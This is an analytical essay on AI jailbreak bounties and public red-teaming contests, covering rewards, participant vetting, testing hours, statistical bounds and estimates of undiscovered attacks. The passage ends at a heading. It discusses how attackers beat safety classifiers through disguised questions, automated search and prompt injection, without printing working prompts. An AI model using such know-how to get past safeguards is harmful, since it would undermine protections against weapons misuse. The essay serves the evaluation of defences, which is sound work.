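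Raising a reward pays people to wait. When OpenAI extended the $50,000 prize to GPT-5.5, anyone who had held back a qualifying jailbreak for that model gained $25,000 by waiting. OpenAI reduced this incentive in its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws when it raised those rewards in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the company would pay the difference to people it had rewarded in the previous 30 days.

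Some finders may prefer to sell a jailbreak elsewhere, or not to sell it at all. Ozment pointed out that a company never hears about flaws that are worth more on the black market than the reward, or that the finder would rather exploit. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a post by the security vendor AISLE, puts exploits for the Chrome and Safari browsers at $3 million. Biology jailbreaks have no public prices, so nobody can say whether a $50,000 reward is above or below what a malicious buyer would offer. The reward also competes with the attention a person gets for publishing a jailbreak of a well-known model, since a bounty winner can't describe the method.

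HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, based on a study with researchers from MIT and Harvard, reports that price alone doesn't control the market for undisclosed software flaws. The researchers found that bounties speed up discovery, especially in less mature software, but thought that paying for better search tools was a more efficient way to reduce the number of flaws attackers might hold. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so its finding that they have limits is more persuasive than its finding that they work. Anthropic provided similar help on a small scale when it gave participants free access to the guarded model along with old questions and their rubrics. A real attacker has to pay for access and work without the rubrics, so in this respect an attack is harder and more expensive for a criminal than the bounty suggests.

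### Software rewards and weapons budgets

OpenAI now pays more for some ordinary security flaws than for a universal jailbreak. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward for exceptional flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. Since November 2026 a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's API can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one still up to $100,000, before bonuses. The widely reported figure of $172,000 is OpenAI's own example, and Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the company hasn't paid anyone that sum. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that the $100,000 base is multiplied by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. The finder's top loyalty status must add another factor of 1.15, since the total is $171,925.

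In another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577, up from $6,500, according to Clubic. That is almost exactly what OpenAI pays for a prompt that defeats its biology safeguards on every test question. The similar amounts don't mean that OpenAI considers the two equally harmful. A bounty has to be large enough to attract people who can find the flaw and might sell it elsewhere, and that amount can be small even when the possible harm is enormous. More professionals hunt for software flaws and more buyers compete for them, so the rewards reflect a market that may not yet exist for jailbreaks.

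The rewards are far smaller than what an organized weapons effort could spend. Ten skilled attackers paid $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year, forty times OpenAI's top prize. Working 2,000 hours each, they would put in 20,000 hours, more than four times the estimated total for Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Some non-state groups could afford this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had built its own plant to produce the gas. A cost to break of $50,000 would not stop such a group.

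Two things reduce this risk. A group that can afford a jailbreaking team can usually also afford chemists and biologists, so it gains less from the model. It would also have to recruit the team in secret, from people who might go to the police, and pay them extra for the risk. A group with money but no scientific expertise is more worrying, because it could hire one good jailbreaker more easily than a whole laboratory staff.

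The cost to break a model is what a jailbreak costs the most capable finder. Dollars are the wrong measure for a lone novice, because a person with no talent for finding jailbreaks might fail no matter how much they spent.

### What a higher reward can mean

A developer might raise its reward because its model has become harder to break. When Google increased its software rewards fivefold in 2024, it said that bugs had become harder to find as its products became more secure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*.

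OpenAI might equally have raised the reward because its program had too few entrants. For someone who values their time at $50 an hour, doubling a $25,000 prize lowers the chance of success needed to justify 100 hours of work from 20 to 10 percent, which attracts people who would not otherwise have entered. OpenAI also opened the program to rolling applications when it raised the reward, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

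Greater concern about misuse is a third possible reason. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* interprets the July increase as a sign that AI safety is becoming more important, but OpenAI's announcement gives no reason. OpenAI may also have been keeping up with competitors. Punto Informatico says that OpenAI's software rewards had been lower than competitors' and mentions a research team that received only $5,000 for a flaw exposing private chats. The July increase took OpenAI's top jailbreak reward from $10,000 below Anthropic's to $15,000 above it.

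Anthropic raised its reward to $35,000 under a new structure meant to encourage participants to look for universal attacks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Participants had already found universal jailbreaks under the earlier rewards, so the increase did not mean that the old reward had gone unclaimed.

Telling the explanations apart requires figures on attackers' effort and success from before and after the change. If attackers put in as many hours as before but succeed less often, the target has probably become harder. If few people were working on it, the reward was too low to attract them. A developer may also raise the reward simply because it is more worried, even if neither figure has changed. Cunningham and colleagues published counts of attempts and successes for each of Anthropic's systems, whereas OpenAI's invitations give only the reward amounts.

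## Who takes part and who does not

A bounty shows how well its participants did against the safeguards, but most of the people a developer worries about don't take part. How much this matters depends on whether attackers can share jailbreaks. If each attacker has to find their own, the risk depends on how well a typical attacker would do, but if one person can find a jailbreak and pass it on, the risk depends on the best attacker. A bounty's participants can easily be better than the typical attacker without including anyone as good as the best.

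### From 800 applications to 183 active participants

Anthropic advertised its 2024 bounty on its website and received 800 applications. The form had questions about experience with jailbreaking and some open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the people with the highest scores. It invited 405 people in total, including six it had recruited in other ways.

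Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 participants were active, meaning they sent the system at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries. Someone could meet that standard in an hour. Participants filed 113 reports in all, so at least 70 active participants filed none. Some of those 70 may have tried hard and found nothing worth reporting, while others probably gave up early, and a count of active participants doesn't distinguish between these groups.

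Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of the people Anthropic invited had tried jailbreaking before, and a fair number were full-time bug-bounty hunters. The group also included academic researchers, university professors and contractors with experience testing language models. A typical misuser probably has less experience than this, so the 2024 result probably overstates how successful typical attackers would be.

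The application grades are weaker evidence of skill, because an application tests how well someone writes about jailbreaking, and an applicant could ask a chatbot to write it. Comparing the grades with what each participant later achieved would show whether Claude 3 Opus had picked skilled attackers.

### What vetting does to the evidence

For its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", people with a record of testing AI models by attacking them, and also reviewed new applications. OpenAI says the application for the standing program that followed asks for a name, an affiliation and experience. This selection probably favors people who know biology, whereas Anthropic's 2024 form favored people who knew jailbreaking.

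Knowledge of biology and experience with jailbreaking both help an attacker. A biologist can tell when an answer is wrong and knows which harmless questions have useful answers, which helps with disguised questions like those that scored well in 2024. An experienced jailbreaker knows how wording affects models and classifiers. A bounty that selects mainly for one of these skills may miss attacks that need both, and a well-funded group could hire both a biologist and a jailbreaker.

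Developers also screen applicants for trustworthiness. They have little choice, because they are asking people to extract weapons information. But the screening excludes the malicious people whose behavior the developer wants to predict. This would not distort the result if malicious people differed from honest testers only in motive, because both would find the same jailbreaks. But malicious people may also persist for years, use stolen accounts or know more about a particular weapon. The operator in the chikungunya case, for example, came back under new identities after a ban, which an honest tester has no reason to do.

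Open contests don't screen participants this way. Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts public competitions in attacking AI models, ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for a prize pool of $171,800, and every model broke its rules in every way the organizers had listed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest that drew 464 people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports on a third contest, with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Each challenge set a model a task from a standard test of AI agents, sometimes with a defense added, and the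 participants beat every challenge.

| Program | How people got in | People | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty, 2024 | Application graded by Claude 3 Opus | 405 invited, 183 active | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers |
| Anthropic, standing program | Application, then an invitation through HackerOne | None on the program page | Latest model with its classifiers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Invitation list and vetted applications | None on the program page | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop |
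| Gray Swan, 2025 | Open to the public | Almost 2,000 | 22 models working as agents |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Online competition | Over 500 | 10 models, with and without defenses |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | Open to the public | 464 | 13 models, classifiers off |

These contests mostly tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. A successful injection reveals nothing about weapons, so the organizers can admit anyone. For the same reason, the success rates are weak evidence about biology safeguards, especially since Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off their classifiers. The contests are better evidence of how a crowd of attackers behaves.

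### Secrecy and the choice of interface

Participants in Anthropic's standing program may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it. Under Anthropic's terms, they need permission to disclose anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants and any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

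Developers have a good reason for secrecy, since a published jailbreak helps unskilled users who copy it. But the terms will put off people who depend on publishing, such as academics who need papers and well-known jailbreakers who may have built a following by posting attacks. Nasr and colleagues printed examples of successful attacks in their paper, and participants in either company's program would have needed permission to do that. The people who stay out for this reason are unlikely to be a random sample, because those with a public record of successful attacks have already shown skill. Their absence weakens a null result as evidence about the best attackers, but much less as evidence about typical ones.

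Anthropic tries to recover some of what it loses this way. One stated purpose of its program is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel, so a participant can pass on an attack that somebody else has posted. Because of the secrecy, though, outsiders still can't tell whether a famous jailbreaker tried and failed or never entered.

The way participants reach the model also affects who does well. A person typing into an app, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, can try dozens of prompts in a day, while a team that sends prompts automatically can try thousands. Limiting a bounty to an app therefore favors people who are good at writing prompts by hand. It probably also favors them over biologists, whose skill in knowing what to ask next goes unused because the developer has chosen the questions in advance.

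Participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty program could send prompts through its programming interface, but automation seems to have played a small part. When Sharma and colleagues excluded queries that arrived much faster than a person could send them, their estimate of 4,720 hours changed by less than 150 hours. Measuring in hours somewhat understates the role of automation, because a script can send many prompts in an hour. Some participants also used other language models to help write their attacks.

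### A few people do most of the work

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active people, about 11 percent of the total, made roughly 88 percent of the attempts and of the successful attacks. That is an average of nearly 4,800 attempts for each of the 50 and about 80 for each of the others. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded at about the same rate as everyone else and won more often mainly because they tried more often. Attackers may still have differed in skill, since better ones may have chosen harder targets.

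Attacks that worked widely came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three different scenarios, and four of these families each came from one person. The largest family worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, making it the closest thing in the contest to a universal jailbreak.

This finding is less striking than it looks because the method grouped attacks by similar wording, and one person's attacks naturally resemble each other. If two people found the same weakness but phrased their attacks differently, the method would have put their attacks in separate families. It is still reasonable to expect that only a handful of people in a crowd of several hundred will find a widely useful attack.

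If so, a bounty with a few hundred participants can come up empty by chance. Suppose that one attacker in 100 could find a universal jailbreak, the value of s in the first section's example. A random group of 183 such attackers would then contain nobody who could do it with probability

0.99^183 ≈ 0.16

or about one time in six. If effort in Anthropic's 2024 bounty was as concentrated as in the Gray Swan contest, about 20 people did most of the work, and a group of 20 would contain nobody who could do it 82 percent of the time. Anthropic didn't choose its participants at random, and people with experience were probably likelier than one in 100 to succeed, so these figures are too pessimistic about the bounty. But they show why losing a few strong entrants to a non-disclosure agreement or a badly filled-in form could change the result, and why a developer should publish how many people did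 most of the attacking along with how many it invited.

### Automated attackers

An automated search can make many attempts by itself, but it did worse than human participants as a group when Nasr and colleagues compared them on the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, sometimes with as few as 50 queries.

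The comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of one search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues think that repeated runs would help the search. If its failures were due only to chance, a second run would raise its success rate to about 90 percent and a third to 97 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because some models were harder for the search to attack than others and would remain so on later runs. By late 2025, a fairly simple program was about as good as a dedicated individual at this kind of attack, although a crowd still found attacks that it missed.

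Automating an attack puts a real attacker at risk of losing accounts, a risk that bounty participants don't face because they have permission to attack. If each message carried a hypothetical 2 percent chance that the developer would close the account, an attacker who sent 800 queries would lose 16 accounts on average, while one who needed only 50 would lose one.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on nearly every harmful prompt. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours on automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or 28 times the company's top bounty reward.

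People typing prompts by hand are therefore a poor stand-in for a capable attacker with money in 2026, though they remain a fair one for a novice using an ordinary app, at least until novices can get an AI agent to run the search for them. A developer can partly make up for this with its own automated testing, as OpenAI does, but then the claim that a jailbreak is hard to find rests mainly on that testing, and the bounty is a check for what it missed. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both human and automated testing, because neither found everything.

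### Advantages that real attackers lack

The best argument for trusting bounty results despite these filters is that participants get help a criminal wouldn't. Participants in Anthropic's programs have received a description of the safeguards, feedback on their answers, practice questions and free access to the model. If experienced people fail with this help, people without it should do worse.

This argument is strong for novices, who are the least able to replace the help, and weaker for experts. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest beat every challenge without knowing which models they were attacking or whether a defense was in place. But most of those defenses were much simpler than Anthropic's classifiers, so the result shows only that good attackers can beat weak defenses without a description of them.

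Some of the feedback may also have helped participants score well with the grader rather than beat the safeguards. And no amount of help for participants replaces a team that would have automated the search or a specialist who refused to sign the agreement.

Anthropic could measure how much the system description and feedback help participants by withholding both from a random half of them and comparing the two groups. The test would need many participants. Successes are concentrated in a few people, so in a small program the group that happened to include the best attacker might do better whether or not it got the help.

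## What hours of testing and time limits can show

Anthropic reports that participants in its 2024 bounty spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Hours are more informative than a count of participants, because some people tried for an afternoon and others may have worked for weeks. An outsider can also use the hours to calculate the highest rate of discovery at which finding no universal jailbreaks would still be unsurprising. That calculation depends on a rough estimate of the hours and on an assumption about attackers that is partly wrong.

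### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Sharma and colleagues had no timesheets, so they estimated testing time from the system's logs. They divided the program's two months into equal intervals, counted those in which a participant sent at least one message, and multiplied the count by the interval length. Someone who sent messages at 10:02, 10:08 and 10:40 gets credit for 15 minutes if the intervals last five minutes, half an hour if they last 15 minutes, and an hour if they last 30. The logs don't show which length is right, because they don't record whether the person was working between messages.

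Sharma and colleagues surveyed participants partway through the program, and 69 of them reported how many hours they had worked. The researchers then chose the length that brought the log-based total for these 69 people closest to their reported total, and applied it to everyone. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The interval is wide because one length doesn't fit everybody. Sharma and colleagues checked the method by repeatedly fitting the length to 45 of the 69 people and predicting the total hours of the other 24. To capture the true total in 90 percent of these trials, they had to widen the interval to run from the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of their simulated estimates.

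Anthropic's announcement gives the effort as ">3,000 hours", which appears to be the low end of the interval rounded down. That is the cautious choice, since more hours would make the safeguards look better. But the true total could be lower still, because people may overstate their hours in a survey. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, though Anthropic told respondents that the $50 fee didn't depend on their answers. If the 69 respondents reported 50% more hours than they worked, the mean estimate falls to about 3,150 and the low end to about 2,160.

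### From a null result to a bound

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that they find none in T hours falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. So if they find none, the rate is below 3/T with 95 percent confidence. That is at most one find per roughly 1,600 hours if testing took 4,720 hours, or one per 1,100 hours if it took 3,242, the low estimate.

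| Average hours per find | Chance of a null result in 3,242 hours | Chance of a null result in 4,720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.9% |
| 1,600 | 13% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 85% | 79% |

The bounty gives good evidence against a rate of one find every few hundred hours. It can't distinguish one find per 20,000 hours from none ever, because testers would usually find nothing in either case.

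The bound also depends on Anthropic's decision not to count the report it traced to a connection fault. If that report counts, the bound loosens to about one find per 1,000 hours.

This calculation requires the number of hours people spent testing, which a program's dates don't show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty ran for three months, but the public invitation doesn't give the hours participants spent on it. If ten people had each spent ten hours and found nothing, the result would rule out only rates above one find per 33 hours of testing.

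At a rate of one find per 1,600 hours, someone who tries for five hours has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a third of the value of s in the first section's example. But 1,000 such people would work 5,000 hours in total and find about three on average, with a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If one of them posts the method, the others can use it.

A popular model can also attract far more hours of attack than a bounty. When Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, people spent more than 10,000 hours on it, over twice the estimated total for the 2024 bounty. Most of them were presumably curious rather than dangerous, but curious people also publish jailbreaks that others can use.

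### Why one hour is not like another

The bound counts a beginner's first hour the same as an expert's 200th, although attackers learn as they work. Suppose an attack always takes one person 100 hours to work out. The 183 active participants would all have failed if each had spent 26 hours, roughly the average, and so would 1,000 people who spent five hours each. Anyone who kept going for 100 hours would have succeeded. In this case the bound overstates the risk from casual attackers and badly understates the risk from persistent ones.

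The total of 4,720 hours doesn't show how evenly the hours were divided among participants. If effort was as concentrated as in the Gray Swan contest, about 20 people spent some 200 hours each, while the others averaged three or four. The bounty would then have been a good test against persistent attackers, but it would have included only about 20 of them.

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A "greybox" fuzzer uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so its chance of hitting a particular error rises during a run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn will systematically understate the remaining risk when applied to greybox fuzzers. An engineer who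 trusts such an estimate might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety she thinks she has. Human attackers similarly learn from blocked prompts, though nobody seems to have measured how fast their success rate rises.

The rate of discovery can also fall when participants run out of ideas or lose interest, and it can jump when somebody invents a new kind of attack. The bound is most useful as a statement about the past. People like these, working for about this long, would probably have found a universal jailbreak if finding one typically took a few hundred hours.

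### Four systems and 21 finds

Anthropic's January 2026 paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, compares four successive system designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that get more than five of eight questions answered. The oldest design has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The next uses a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third, a two-stage design, screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The newest replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

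Because the systems received different amounts of testing, Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of finds by the number of queries. They count only people whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, to leave out anyone using the free access for something else. The last column below adds exact Poisson intervals, which are not from the paper. They show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed rate if finds occur independently.

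| System | Model guarded | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

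All four intervals overlap, and a single rate of 1.2 finds per 100,000 queries is consistent with every row. If the four systems were equally hard to break, counts at least this uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time.

Anthropic says in its summary of the paper that the newest system has the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested. That is true of the observed rates, but one more find would have raised the newest system's rate to 1.0, higher than the rates of both the exchange classifier and the two-stage system. Its interval would lie entirely below the oldest system's only if there had been about 560,000 queries and still just one find.

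Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test, and the evidence of progress looks stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had eight finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large in the newer systems' favor would appear less than 5 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break than the oldest one, but it gives little basis for ranking the newer ones against each other.

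The intervals are probably too narrow because the finds aren't independent. A participant who discovers one weakness may submit several reports based on it, so the 13 finds against the oldest system could come from a few people.

The results for universal jailbreaks are even weaker evidence. Four attacks got all eight questions answered on the oldest system, one on the exchange classifier and none on the newest. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time. A test of that size could therefore easily find none even on a system no better than the oldest. For the two-stage system, the paper reports only that no jailbreak got all the answers in detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is a stricter criterion than the half-score rule. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it.

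Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no universal jailbreak. That puts the upper bound on the discovery rate at one per 580 hours, which is looser than the 2024 bound because the test was smaller. The two totals may also not be comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours with five-minute intervals, which leave out any longer pause for thought.

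### What the discovery times measure

The paper also reports participants' estimates of how long attacks took to develop, but the four main figures don't measure the same thing.

| System | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 27 hours | Average for the four attacks that got all eight questions answered |
| Exchange classifier | 100 hours | The only attack that got all eight answered |
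| Two-stage | 33 hours | Average for the high-risk finds |
| Probe and classifier | 30 hours | The only high-risk find |

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the newest system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But the minimum tends to be lower when there are more finds. If each find took 30 hours on average on every system, with the random spread that a constant rate implies, the fastest of 13 finds would take a little over two hours on average, while a single find would take 30 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues prefer finds per query as their main measure because they expect the other measures to depend more on the amount of testing.

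These times also leave out the hours spent by people who failed. The person who broke the newest system needed 30 hours, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours to get that one success. At $50 an hour, the successful attacker's work comes to $1,500 and the group's to about $87,000. The group's total is more useful for predicting how many attackers in a large group will succeed.

### What changed between the tests

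Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and explained more clearly what it meant by a universal jailbreak. The steeper rewards, practice questions and free access described earlier also began then.

Some of these changes should have helped attackers. Practice material makes a good submission easier to produce, and returning participants would have brought experience from earlier rounds. If so, the newer systems faced stronger attackers, and they improved by more than the table shows.

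The 2024 questions varied widely in difficulty, so replacing four of them could easily have raised or lowered the number of attacks that got past the five-question mark. The two newest systems faced the same revised test, which makes them the fairest pair to compare. If the newest system had the same rate of finds as the two-stage system, it would have had one find or none about 48 percent of the time, so their results are statistically indistinguishable.

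The models behind the safeguards also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much when comparing the oldest system with the exchange classifier, because the earlier Anthropic work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. This is plausible for getting past the safeguards, but less certain for the quality of the answers, since stronger models lose less accuracy when a jailbreak makes them work with disguised text.

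### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told people whether an answer had enough detail to pass. On 5 February, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

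In all, 13,960 people tried Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, in more than 800,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports only 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. These figures match Anthropic's count of the people who passed at least one question, a cutoff it used to focus on attackers with some skill. Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

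Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did on the sixth and seventh. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic judged a second winner's method borderline universal, because the winner had to type in parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the method substantially to pass some others. The other two winners got detailed answers to every question without a universal method. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than the prizes it had promised.

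The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions. Most people who got a refusal tried again.

This test differed from the 2024 bounty in too many ways to show that a crowd broke in a week what invited experts couldn't break in two months.

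| | Private bounty, 2024 | Demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| People | 183 active | 339 who passed a question, out of 13,960 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 for the 339, over 10,000 for everyone |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, one resubmission | Immediate automated grading |
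| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The most important difference is how strict the classifiers were. The 2024 prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which left attackers few harmless-looking phrasings that could get through. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which version the demonstration used, but it was probably the updated one, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. If so, the demonstration tested a system much closer to a usable product, and its result is more relevant to the safeguards customers encounter.

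Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because grading was immediate and the classifiers stayed unchanged all week. On a live product, Anthropic could have fixed weaknesses and investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers.

Even without these differences, the two results would hardly conflict. If the true rate in both tests were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of testing, testers in the 2024 bounty would have had about a 28 percent chance of finding none.

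According to Anthropic's 2026 summary, people found one universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program" against the company's first generation of classifiers. The program appears to be the demonstration, since no one found a universal jailbreak in the 2024 bounty. The summary and the paper on the 2024 bounty therefore report different results for what sounds like the same test.

### What a closing date hides

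If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, no one would have passed all eight levels. Two people besides the winners had passed seven levels when it ended, and they might have passed the eighth in a longer test. The prizes may have affected the winners' timing as much as the difficulty did, since the first complete passes came only three or four days after Anthropic offered money.

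Software bounties provide better data on how discoveries arrive over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne. The rate of discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, weekly discoveries fall to about 40 percent of their first-week level by week 10 and 16 percent by week 100, but never reach zero.

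If the formula held from the first day, a program that closed after eight weeks would have found only about a third of what it would find in a year. In practice, most programs made the majority of their finds in an early peak, but Twitter's came at an almost constant rate, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after the program launched. Still, a short program can easily miss a large share of what a longer one would find.

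Part of the decline comes from researchers leaving rather than from flaws running out. Maillart and colleagues found that when a new program launched, existing ones received about one fewer report that month. They also found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one program, while total finds grow slightly faster than the number of researchers. They advise recruiting new participants instead of trying to keep those who have done well. A jailbreak bounty that extends its deadline for the same invited group may therefore gain less than one that admits new people.

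Jailbreak bounties are only partly comparable to software bounties. Researchers in a software bounty find dozens or hundreds of separate flaws, while those in a jailbreak bounty look for one rare kind of attack and may find none. Companies also replace AI models every few months, whereas they keep software for years. Anthropic's standing program has no closing date, but its target changes to the latest model, so the time spent on any one model is still limited.

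### Estimating what nobody has found

The pattern of discoveries can also indicate how much remains undiscovered. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces one method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who needed to estimate the probability of events they had never seen when they were working to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. Their estimator uses the number of things that have been seen exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably others that haven't been seen at all.

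Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to software testing by treating it like a survey of species in a rain forest. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of samples, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is a new kind is

f₁ / n

Ecologists also estimate how many kinds remain unseen. With f₂ for the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the Chao1 estimate is

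((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose two bounties each uncover eight different jailbreak methods. The first receives 20 reports, with three methods appearing once and two appearing twice. The chance that the next report uses a new method is 3/20, or 15 percent, and about two methods remain unseen. The second receives only ten reports, with six methods appearing once and two appearing twice. The chance of a new method is then 60 percent, and about eight methods remain unseen. Either developer could accurately announce "eight methods found and fixed," but the second model would still have about as many methods left to find.

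Capture-recapture estimates how many jailbreak methods exist by comparing the findings of two groups that work separately. Suppose one team finds six methods and another finds five, three of which the first team also found. The first team found 60 percent of the second team's methods, so it has probably found about 60 percent of all methods, which puts the total at about ten. The teams have found eight between them, so about two are still unknown. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy methods, as human attackers probably do.

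These methods don't work directly on a null result. If testers find no universal jailbreaks, none has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is falsely reassuring. Böhme's solution is to count a more common event. When he ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and it caused no crashes, he counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 8 in 10 million. An input that caused a previously unseen crash would also take a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than the chance that it would take a new path.

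A developer could do the same with partial jailbreaks. Anthropic analyzed 85 reports from 2024, many of which described jailbreaks that got at least one question answered. If reviewers sorted the reports by method and counted the methods that appeared only once, they could estimate the chance that the next report would contain a new method. An undiscovered universal jailbreak would normally be a new method, so the chance that the next report contained one would normally be no higher. Anthropic hasn't published such a count or said how many of the 13 finds against its oldest 2026 system used the same approach.

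The estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the Good-Turing estimate is too high when one test reveals many new things. In their example, a single run reaches so much new code that the estimated "probability" jumps above ten. They correct this by counting the runs that contain something seen only once, not the things themselves. For a bounty, this means that a report with five new tricks should count once. Learning makes the estimate too low, as it does in greybox fuzzing.

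Böhme adds that his estimates apply only to inputs that his fuzzer can generate. Reports from a bounty can likewise help estimate which methods its participants would have found with more time, but not which methods only other people would think of.

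## What people outside the bounties found

In one case published by Anthropic, no bounty participant got the company's two-stage classifier system to answer all eight weapons questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed "substantial effort and automated tools".

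### How much a bounty can miss

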